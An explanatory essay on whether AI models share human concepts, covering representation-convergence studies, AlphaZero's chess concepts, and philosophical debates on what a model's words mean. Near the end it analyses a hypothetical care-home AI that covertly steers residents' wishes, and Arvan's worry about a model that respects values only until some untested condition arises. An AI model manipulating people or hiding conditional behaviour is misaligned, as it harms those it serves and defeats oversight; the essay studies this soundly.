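When models share a grouping with people, they could easily have learned it from human text. Suppose one witness reports a green car, and a second witness, who has only read the first one's statement, agrees. The second witness adds no evidence about the car. A text-only model that groups robins with sparrows is in much the same position, because it would give the same answer whether it had found a real division in nature or copied one that people had already drawn.

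Learners that have had less contact with human text provide better evidence of whether the agreement comes from people or from the world. Researchers have studied models that learned from pictures, models of unrelated languages, and a program that taught itself chess. Each case removes part of the human contribution, though none removes all of it.

### Pictures and captions

The best-known argument for convergence is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks trained on different material are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato, who compared what we perceive to shadows on the wall of a cave. On this view, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, and a network that gets good enough at predicting either will end up representing that world.

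Their test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the pictures' captions. A vision model turned the pictures into embeddings, and a language model did the same with the captions. For each picture, the researchers found the ten most similar pictures, and for its caption, the ten most similar captions. They counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten similar pictures. If three of the ten match, that picture scores 0.3. The average over all the pictures is 1 if the lists always match, and about 0.01 if they match only by chance.

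Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, and agreement also rose with the quality of the vision model. But the score reached only 0.16, so the two lists of ten usually shared one or two items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference. Agreement was higher for CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, so human text can also raise the score when it is used to train the vision model.

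"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend to prefer simple solutions. The preference for simplicity is a learning bias the networks share, so even complete convergence would not show that the world alone had determined the result.

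They also offer a mathematical argument. Some learners end up with embeddings in which the similarity of two things depends on how often they occur together, compared with chance:

similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + a constant

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scenes contain a lemon, 40 contain a knife and 10 contain both. By chance, both would appear in only 2 scenes, so the ratio inside the brackets is 5. If everything in a scene leaves exactly one trace in a picture and one in a text, learners of pictures and learners of text will both find a ratio of 5, and therefore the same similarity.

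Real writers leave things out, which does no harm if they do it at random. If they mention a random half of the knives, 20 texts have a knife, 5 have both a knife and a lemon, and the ratio is still 5. But people tend to omit what readers can guess. If they skip half of the knives that lie beside lemons and none of the others, 35 texts have a knife, 5 have both, and the ratio falls to 2.9. The text learner then finds lemons and knives less alike than the picture learner does.

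Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires this one-to-one match, which doesn't always hold. For example, words can't fully describe a total eclipse, and no picture conveys a belief in freedom of speech. They expect models to agree only to the extent that their data contain the same information, and they found that more detailed captions increased the agreement. They also point out that developers often want AI to think like humans, which could push models towards human representations even if others would work as well.

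### How much pictures and text share

Later studies have narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways larger models can seem more alike than they are. Some similarity measures give higher scores to embeddings with more dimensions, even when the models are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to match by luck.

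To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures, recalculated the scores, and counted only agreement above what the shuffled data produced. A standard measure of how well two models' overall arrangements match had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For the overlap of nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that better models increasingly agree on which things are neighbors, but not on how far apart things are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise reports that models share more links between things that aren't nearest neighbors than chance predicts, but that no trend with model size has been established.

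The strongest criticism is that the models may agree because the collection of pictures is small. A set of 1,024 pictures may contain only a few cars, so each car's nearest neighbors in both models will be the other cars. With millions of pictures, its nearest neighbors in the vision model can be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the language model are captions about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* with one vision model, DINOv2, and one language model, OpenLLaMA 3B.

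| Pictures to choose neighbors from | Overlap of the ten nearest | Match of the single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so the larger number of pictures alone doesn't explain the drop. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of a collection as neighbors, whatever its size, the agreement between pictures and text stayed stable. The vision and language models therefore seem to agree on broad categories but not on which members of a category are most alike.

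A further experiment, using photographs from 1,000 categories and long captions, supports this less clearly. Vision and language models agreed at 0.79 on how similar whole categories are, compared with at least 0.94 for pairs of vision models. Within a category, agreement between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of the level between vision models, about the same proportion as for whole categories. The proportion was lowest, at 51% to 58%, when the measure ranked all pairs of photographs together.

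Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that, among the strongest recent ones, higher scores on knowledge and reasoning tests no longer came with more agreement with vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to poor captions. Across 21 language models, agreement with a vision model correlated with scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, at 0.66 when people had written detailed captions and at 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy ones. Summaries a tenth as long as the detailed captions still gave 0.59, so clear information seems to matter more than length. This fits the argument in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) that the usual measures of agreement mix real disagreement between models with noise in the captions.

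With good captions, the best pairs of vision and language models scored above 0.3, about twice the original maximum. Two models of the same kind scored roughly 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues also used collections of 1,024 pictures, so the objection about fine distinctions still applies. Agreement did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematics problems, which suggests that it depends on knowledge of the visible world rather than general ability.

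### Who took the photographs

A model that learned from photographs without captions has still learned from human choices, even though it can't have copied anyone's words. People photograph birds on feeders far more often than the gravel beside them. They center one object in the frame and choose the angle that makes it easiest to recognize. A Wikipedia editor then picks the picture that best illustrates an article. Pictures and text may therefore agree on broad categories partly because people choose what to photograph using the same categories they use in writing.

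Captions can preserve much of the similarity people see between scenes. In Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, 63 people arranged 100 scenes by similarity, and in a separate session did the same with a one-sentence caption for each scene. The average arrangements of scenes and captions had a correlation of 0.781. The researchers attribute this to stable relations in the external world. But the scenes came from a set chosen to be as varied as possible, which makes agreement easier, just as mixing fruit with gems does. People also wrote the captions, and presumably mentioned what people notice.

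### One story in three languages

If models only reproduced the habits of one language, models of different languages should not match. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of BERT, an older text-only model, trained on one language each: English, Chinese and French. Each version processed *The Little Prince* in its own language. Because the numbers in an embedding have no fixed order or direction, the researchers used half of the story's roughly 1,650 sentences to find the rotation that best aligned two models. They then checked how well the rotated embeddings matched on the other half.

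Relative to untrained models, the correlation rose from 0.05 in the first layer to 0.15 in the later middle layers. That is a weak match, but none of the models had learned from the others' languages. English and French matched each other better than either matched Chinese, so relations between languages, or between the cultures that use them, still affected the match.

The same study used brain scans of 49 English, 35 Chinese and 29 French speakers who had listened to the story. For each listener, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts brain activity from the embeddings of the model for that listener's language. A formula fitted to an English speaker predicted brain activity in Chinese and French speakers hearing the same sentences in their own languages almost as well as it did in other English speakers. The main exceptions were brain areas that process speech sounds.

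Zada and colleagues conclude that shared meaning comes from "our interactions with one another and our shared world." Their evidence can't separate the two. It makes the quirks of any single language an unlikely explanation, but speakers of all three languages have the same kinds of eyes, hands and families, and have been translating one another's books for centuries. They would therefore be as likely to share a grouping that depends on being human as one that doesn't.

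### A chess player without human teachers

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Any concept it shares with human players must therefore come from the rules of chess or from the way it learns.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in the network by fitting simple formulas to predict them from its internal activity. These concepts included whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and how safe a king was. For many concepts, the predictions were poor on the untrained network and much better after training. AlphaZero's implicit piece values also approached those in chess books, where a queen is worth about nine pawns.

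This is strong evidence for convergence, since the network had no one to copy. A queen can do more than a pawn no matter who is playing, and any learner must account for that to win. But chess is a narrow domain with fixed rules and a single goal. The researchers also searched mainly for concepts that people already had. When they used a method that doesn't require a list of human concepts, most of the patterns in the network's later layers remained unexplained.

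AlphaZero's training can also lead to different answers when the rules don't favor one. In a famous opening, Black has two replies that experts consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave nearly as much to the other reply. Learners may likewise agree on the divisions that matter for prediction, while accident or the needs of their species settle the rest, such as the exact border between green and blue.

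Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that human concepts fade in the deeper layers of another grandmaster-level network. Formulas recovered concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy from the early layers, but only 50% to 65% from the deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people lack, or they may discard information the network no longer needs once it has nearly chosen a move.

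### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared a continuation that it rated higher with lower-rated ones from the same search. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that was stronger throughout the higher-rated continuation and involved as few of the network's internal values as possible. Each such direction was a candidate concept that might explain why AlphaZero rated that continuation higher.

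They applied two filters. For the first, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They dropped the concept if this training helped no more than training on random positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from grandmasters' games could. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

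Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve four puzzles per concept. Next they saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, with no explanation or name for the concept. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
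| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to tempt Black into driving it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. White loses nothing by the detour, and it leaves a weakness near Black's king. That weakness later lets White give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. Players already know each of these ideas, but they seldom combine them like this. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The grandmaster described another of AlphaZero's plans for the same concept as "not natural."

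The study had only four players, so it can demonstrate an effect but not reliably measure its size. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. None of them studied unrelated AlphaZero positions for comparison. Even so, the results suggest that a learner without human data can form concepts that are new to the best human players, and that those players can apply them to new positions after about four examples. Such a concept is specific to the model before the lesson, but unlike grue, it helps people win games once they grasp it.

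### Natural abstraction

The researcher John Wentworth proposes a general form of the convergence view, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts. Most human concepts would then translate into the internal language of a powerful AI. His main argument is that only a little information about any system matters to things far away from it. A balloon contains many molecules, but someone across the room needs to know little more than its temperature, pressure and volume. Any learner with limited memory has reason to track those few quantities, whatever its senses or upbringing.

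Wentworth guesses in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) that this hypothesis is his main point of disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to destroy humanity. He takes Yudkowsky to believe that a powerful AI would think in concepts so foreign that it could not reliably represent what human instructions mean. Wentworth gives this view a 10% to 20% chance of being right.

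Yudkowsky's reply below the post is more moderate. He would not be surprised if an AI had a distinct concept of electrons, because electrons are part of the environment that everyone has to predict. He expects larger differences in concepts about what to do, and the largest in concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker, such as "easy to understand". Nothing is easy in itself, and a mind that never experiences effort might not have that category. He thinks human values largely depend on the thinker in this way. He also suspects that most of his disagreement with Wentworth is about whether developers can reliably give an AI the goals they intend.

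Another commenter answers that people are part of the environment too. An AI that has to predict what people will do must learn what they find easy and what they care about. This applies especially to language models, which are at first trained only to predict what people write. Categories that depend on human minds are real regularities in their data, so learning them improves prediction. But this also means that finding such a category in a language model can't show that a learner that didn't have to predict people would have it.

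The chess results partly support each side. AlphaZero learned human piece values by itself, as Wentworth would expect, but it also learned concepts that grandmasters found unnatural. People could learn some of those concepts, which suggests that translation is possible. But the researchers tested only the small fraction that passed their filters, and nobody knows how many of the others people could learn.

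### Colors, objects and quantities

How well copying explains the agreement depends on the subject. It is the best explanation for color, because the closeness of violet to red depends on human eyes, and the Russian division of blue, which GPT-4 reproduced, depends on language.

A result from Huh and colleagues seems to count against this. They also arranged colors by how often the colors occur together in a set of small photographs, and the arrangement roughly matched both the one in human perception and the one language models learn from text. Patterns of color in the world could therefore produce part of the human arrangement without any words. But digital cameras record three amounts of light because human eyes have three types of color receptor, so the cameras had already discarded most of what a different kind of eye might have used to tell colors apart.

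Agreement about objects could more easily come from the world. Feathers, beaks, wings and eggs go together in nature, so a learner that notices one can predict the rest, and it will predict better if it treats birds as a group. Vision models and language models agree most on broad categories like this. It is less clear whether agreement about which birds are typical comes from the world, since typicality may depend partly on which birds people encounter.

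The case for convergence is strongest for quantities. The number 331 is closer in value to 357 than to 231, whatever the notation and whoever is counting. Models represent these differences in value, even though they also group numbers by their digits.

Shared learning biases could contribute in all three areas. The chains of invented color words suggested this but did not settle it. A cleaner test would need data that people neither wrote nor framed, such as footage from automatic cameras that point in random directions and record ultraviolet and infrared light. If a vision model trained on this footage still separated birds from fish, copying people could hardly be the reason. If it also put violet next to red, the usual explanation of why people do so would need revision.

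## Whether shared similarity fixes what a model's words mean

A model could group colors exactly as people do and still not mean green by "green". Suppose a community used "green" to mean grue, which applies to things that are green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Both meanings fit every emerald examined so far, so this community could have written almost the same text as we have. A model trained on their text would have almost the same embeddings as one trained on ours. If the word means something different in the two models, the difference must come from something other than their similarity spaces.

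Philosophers disagree about what could fix the meaning of a model's words. Some think the words get their meaning from the people who wrote the training text. Others think they may mean something foreign to us, or nothing at all.

### Inheriting reference from text

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) compares two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. Ants might trace it in the sand by chance, or a logic student called Luke might read it somewhere and send it in a message. The ants' trail is not about anyone, but Luke's message is a false statement about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even though Luke's only belief about Peano describes Kurt Gödel, who did prove it. Luke's word refers to Peano because its history runs back through other speakers to Peano himself.

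Words for kinds of things can work in the same way. In an example from Hilary Putnam, someone who can't tell elms from beeches points at an elm and calls it a beech. The statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when this speaker uses it. The speaker relies on a community whose experts know the difference. In the speaker's own similarity space, elms and beeches may lie in the same place. If a model's words refer in this way, its "green" could refer to green even if it drew the border with blue in a different place than people do.

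Some critics argue that a text-only model's words can't refer because the model has received only strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people had used those strings to refer, and that Luke needed no contact with Peano to refer to him. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to chat normally, most people would presumably accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. They leave open whether a model likewise belongs to a community of speakers.

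But Izzy is human and can intend to use words as others do. Saul Kripke, who developed this account of names, pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. He therefore required that people who pick up a name intend to use it for whatever the person they heard it from was referring to. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that language models have no intentions and argues that they don't need any. Kripke's requirement is meant to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and training does this for a model by making it use words as its training text does. After that, the words keep their reference unless the model intends to change it, which a system without intentions cannot do.

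Koch extends the argument to words that people introduce with samples, such as "water", "tiger" and "money". Such a word applies to anything of the same type as the samples. Any sample belongs to many types, so Goodman's riddle applies here too. But on Koch's account, the people who introduced the word have already settled which type is meant, and the model inherits the result.

This fits "water" better than "green" or "harm", neither of which Koch discusses. Water's chemical composition settles hard cases, regardless of what people think. Nothing similar settles whether a blue-green vase is green, or whether deceiving patients for their own good harms them. A model could inherit the word "harm" along with people's uncertainty about where it applies.

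Further training may also undo inherited reference. Koch thinks a model acquires this reference while learning to predict text, and accepts that engineers could train a system to depart from human usage. Something similar happened when Zhang and colleagues rewarded small networks for communicating about colors. The networks' "green" could come to cover scattered patches of color. The reward didn't keep "green" in line with human use, so Koch's argument gives no reason to think the word still referred to green.

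### Grammar or intentions

The philosopher Mitchell Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, accepts Koch's conclusion but not his argument. He doubts that models use words in "just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Some of those texts record people apologizing, or describing a beach ball in front of them as red, and a model without senses can't use "red" that way. Koch could answer that a word only has to keep standing for the same thing, even if a model can't use it in every way people do. Green also objects that the argument covers only words that refer, which leaves out words such as "and" and "all".

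Green's own argument relies on what J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Someone who knows only which Swahili words are nouns and which are verbs can say "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means the dog barks. The words keep their ordinary meaning, so the speaker may say something true. Dust that settled by chance in the shape of that sentence would contain no words, because grammar played no part in forming it. Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words keep their ordinary meaning, whether or not the models understand them.

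In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that meaning requires intentions. "A bat is stuck in the window" can be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita says it because she believes an animal is stuck there, but everyone else can see that it's a baseball bat. Most people would judge that she has said something false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that all words need intentions behind them, not just ambiguous ones, because any string of letters has countless possible interpretations.

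These intentions need not be conscious. Sita's concept of the animal only has to lead her to say the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models lack even this link between concept and word, because training teaches them which tokens follow which, not what the tokens stand for. On their view, we read meaning into a model's output as we might with the ants' trail, and we can still learn true things by doing so.

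Hattiangadi and Schoubye rest part of their case on the claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about, which is true only at the model's input, before the surrounding words affect the embedding. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on BERT in which different senses of an ambiguous word formed separate clusters. Models therefore have internal states that differ between the two kinds of bat and can affect what they write next, which is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita. They could still reply that a cluster isn't about animals unless something connects it to animals.

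Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the training text had been in that language and had the same statistical patterns, the model would have ended up with the same weights. They conclude that models respond to patterns and not to meaning. The example of the grue community supports the same conclusion, but someone who thinks reference depends on history can accept it. Putnam imagined a planet where people use the word "water" for a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different composition. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water", yet the word refers to a different liquid on each. If people can refer to one liquid without being able to tell it from another, a model's inability to detect a change of meaning doesn't show that its words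 are meaningless.

Similarity matters more if a word gets its meaning from how the user's concepts relate to one another, a view called conceptual role semantics. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the same relations can hold among very different things. A statement joined by "and" is true only when both parts are true, just as some electrical circuits are on only when both inputs are on. The similarities among colors form a much more distinctive pattern, and Kawakita and colleagues' program used that pattern alone to match most of GPT-4's colors with people's. But the researchers already knew that both tables of similarities were about the same colors. The pattern can show which color a word stands for if we already know that it stands for a color, but it can't show that the word stands for anything.

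### Meanings that people lack

If models' words do have meanings, those meanings may not be human ones. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine an AI system that searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and other sources to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an unknown disease, but it might also fit no human category, in which case we would have no translation for the system's word for it, if it had one.

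Cappelen and Dever also argue that what gives words their meaning can differ between kinds of language user. The names people use may get their meaning through chains of speakers because we use names to share information about distant people and things. If a system used words for other purposes, they might get their meaning differently. For example, the meaning of "snow is white" in GPT-3's output might depend on how Common Crawl, a web archive that supplied much of its training text, extracts and stores pages.

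They accept that not just anything can determine meaning. Someone who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing because of where its quartz crystals are needs to explain how crystals could do that. The Common Crawl suggestion seems to need the same kind of explanation, since it isn't clear how a way of storing pages could make a sentence about snow mean something else.

Cappelen and Dever think we could communicate with such systems anyway. We could look for the human concept that plays the most similar role, or learn the foreign concept, perhaps from examples. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves did something like the latter when they solved new puzzles after seeing a few of its solutions.

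Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, separates three possibilities that Cappelen and Dever group together. A language might have words for grue-like categories, it might build sentences from something other than names and predicates, or its sentences might not be true or false. Eklund doesn't count grue-like words as truly alien, because "grue" works like any other adjective. He believes languages with a truly alien structure are possible, but warns that apparent examples can turn out to be ordinary. In a language whose sentences were pairs of names, "Socrates Plato" might just mean that Socrates is Plato.

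Eklund sees no reason why an AI system could not learn a human language with the structure that language actually has. There would be less reason to expect that structure in a language the system developed itself.

The model-specific groupings researchers have found so far are closer to Eklund's grue-like kind. People can easily describe what 331 and 231 have in common, or what "Give me a lack answer" does to Gemma, once someone points it out. But even a category that isn't alien in Eklund's sense can cause a misunderstanding.

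### Arvan's argument from grue

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that no amount of testing can tell developers what a model will do, even if they set aside what its words mean. He draws on Goodman's riddle and on Kripke's rule-following puzzle, in which a pupil's past sums fit both addition and "quaddition". The two rules give different answers to some sums the pupil hasn't tried. A model's past behavior likewise fits countless functions that differ in untested cases. One function might be to respect human values, and another to respect them until a condition arises that the tests never included. Arvan adds in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025) that the possible prompts and situations are practically endless. He concludes that researchers can't reliably align models with human values.

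Lewis's appeal to naturalness doesn't help here, because it concerns what a word means, not what its user will do next.

Training allows the kind of gap Arvan describes. Suppose two models make identical predictions except in one situation, which occurs in one in a billion passages. There, one model's average of −log p is worse by 10, a very large difference. Its average over all passages is worse by only 0.00000001, so an ordinary test of prediction would not reveal the gap. If the situation became common, the two models would behave very differently.

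An obvious reply is that the same is true of other people. Everything a friend has done fits both "keeps promises" and "keeps promises until 2100", and we trust friends anyway. By the same argument, we couldn't know that gravity will work next year. We normally assume the simpler explanation is right. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a LessWrong post, presents the answer that this assumption may be safe for nature but not for language models, whose learning algorithms can have complex unintended consequences as conditions change.

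Another answer is that other people have brains like ours and learned words as children in the same kind of world, so we can use ourselves as a guide to how they will behave. Models had no such childhood, and they sometimes generalize in ways people don't expect. In the experiments described earlier, models applied the names of new objects more broadly than people did, and training on insecure code changed their answers on unrelated subjects.

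But this answer weakens Arvan's claim that the task is impossible. If knowing about a friend's biology helps rule out strange alternatives without giving us certainty, then other background knowledge could do the same for models, and the question becomes how much of it we have. Developers know how they built a model and what text it learned from, and they can run it thousands of times and examine its internal activity.

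Testing also supports firm conclusions about cases like those tested. If a model fails in a share p of situations, its chance of passing all n randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A model that passes 3,000 random tests therefore probably fails in less than 0.1% of such situations. The calculation doesn't cover situations unlike those the tests came from, where Arvan's worry remains serious.

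### One instruction in two situations

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer points out that a far more capable system may face options that human concepts fit poorly. More capable systems may face such options often.

Suppose an AI system helps run a care home under the instruction "Never harm the residents." Each action has two scores from 0 to 10, one for injury and one for loss of choice.

| Action | Injury | Loss of choice |
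|---|---|---|
| Serving tea (known to be harmless) | 0 | 0 |
| Dragging a resident to bed (known to be harmful) | 6 | 8 |
| Locking a resident in a cold room | 7 | 9 |
| Steering what residents want | 0 | 10 |

No human carer could manage the last action. The system has learned to time its remarks so that residents come to want whatever it has planned for them. They stay healthy and content, and never object.

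A person and the model each judge a new action by the known example closest to it. The person measures distance by adding the difference in injury to the difference in loss of choice. The model does the same but counts loss of choice only a tenth as much. Nobody noticed this during training because every action that caused injury also took away choice, so both measures gave the same answers.

| New action | Person's distance from the harmful and harmless examples | Model's distance from the harmful and harmless examples |
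|---|---|---|
| Locking a resident in a cold room | 2 and 16 | 1.1 and 7.9 |
| Steering what residents want | 8 and 10 | 6.2 and 1 |

Both reject the cold room. The person also rejects steering, though not by much, while the model finds it very similar to serving tea.

If the model's words inherit their reference, its "harm" means harm and it has made a mistake, like the person who called an elm a beech. If its concepts are foreign to us, its "harm" may mean something closer to injury, and it has followed the instruction as it understands it. The residents lose their choice either way, so it matters more to them whether the model accepts correction, as most people would if an expert told them the tree was an elm.

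Cappelen and Dever discuss a similar law against harming humans. If an AI system lacks our concept of harm, they suggest checking whether facts about human flourishing determine the concept it has instead. This model might pass such a check, since injury clearly matters to flourishing. The check would need to include cases in which injury occurs without loss of choice, or the reverse.

The person's two distances for steering, 8 and 10, are also fairly close. Real people might disagree about whether healthy, content residents have been harmed. If they did, a model that matched human similarity perfectly would inherit the disagreement, so closer agreement with people would not settle what the model should do.

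The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a model can behave safely without fully human-like motives. For example, a model with an odd concept of harm might still be safe if it asked the staff before doing anything unfamiliar. But recognizing what is unfamiliar also depends on similarity. Steering is 8 units from the nearest familiar example for the person but only 1 unit for the model, so the model would not ask. A rule that staff must approve every change in how the system talks to residents would avoid this problem. The model would still have to share the staff's idea of what counts as a change and as approval, but not their idea of harm.
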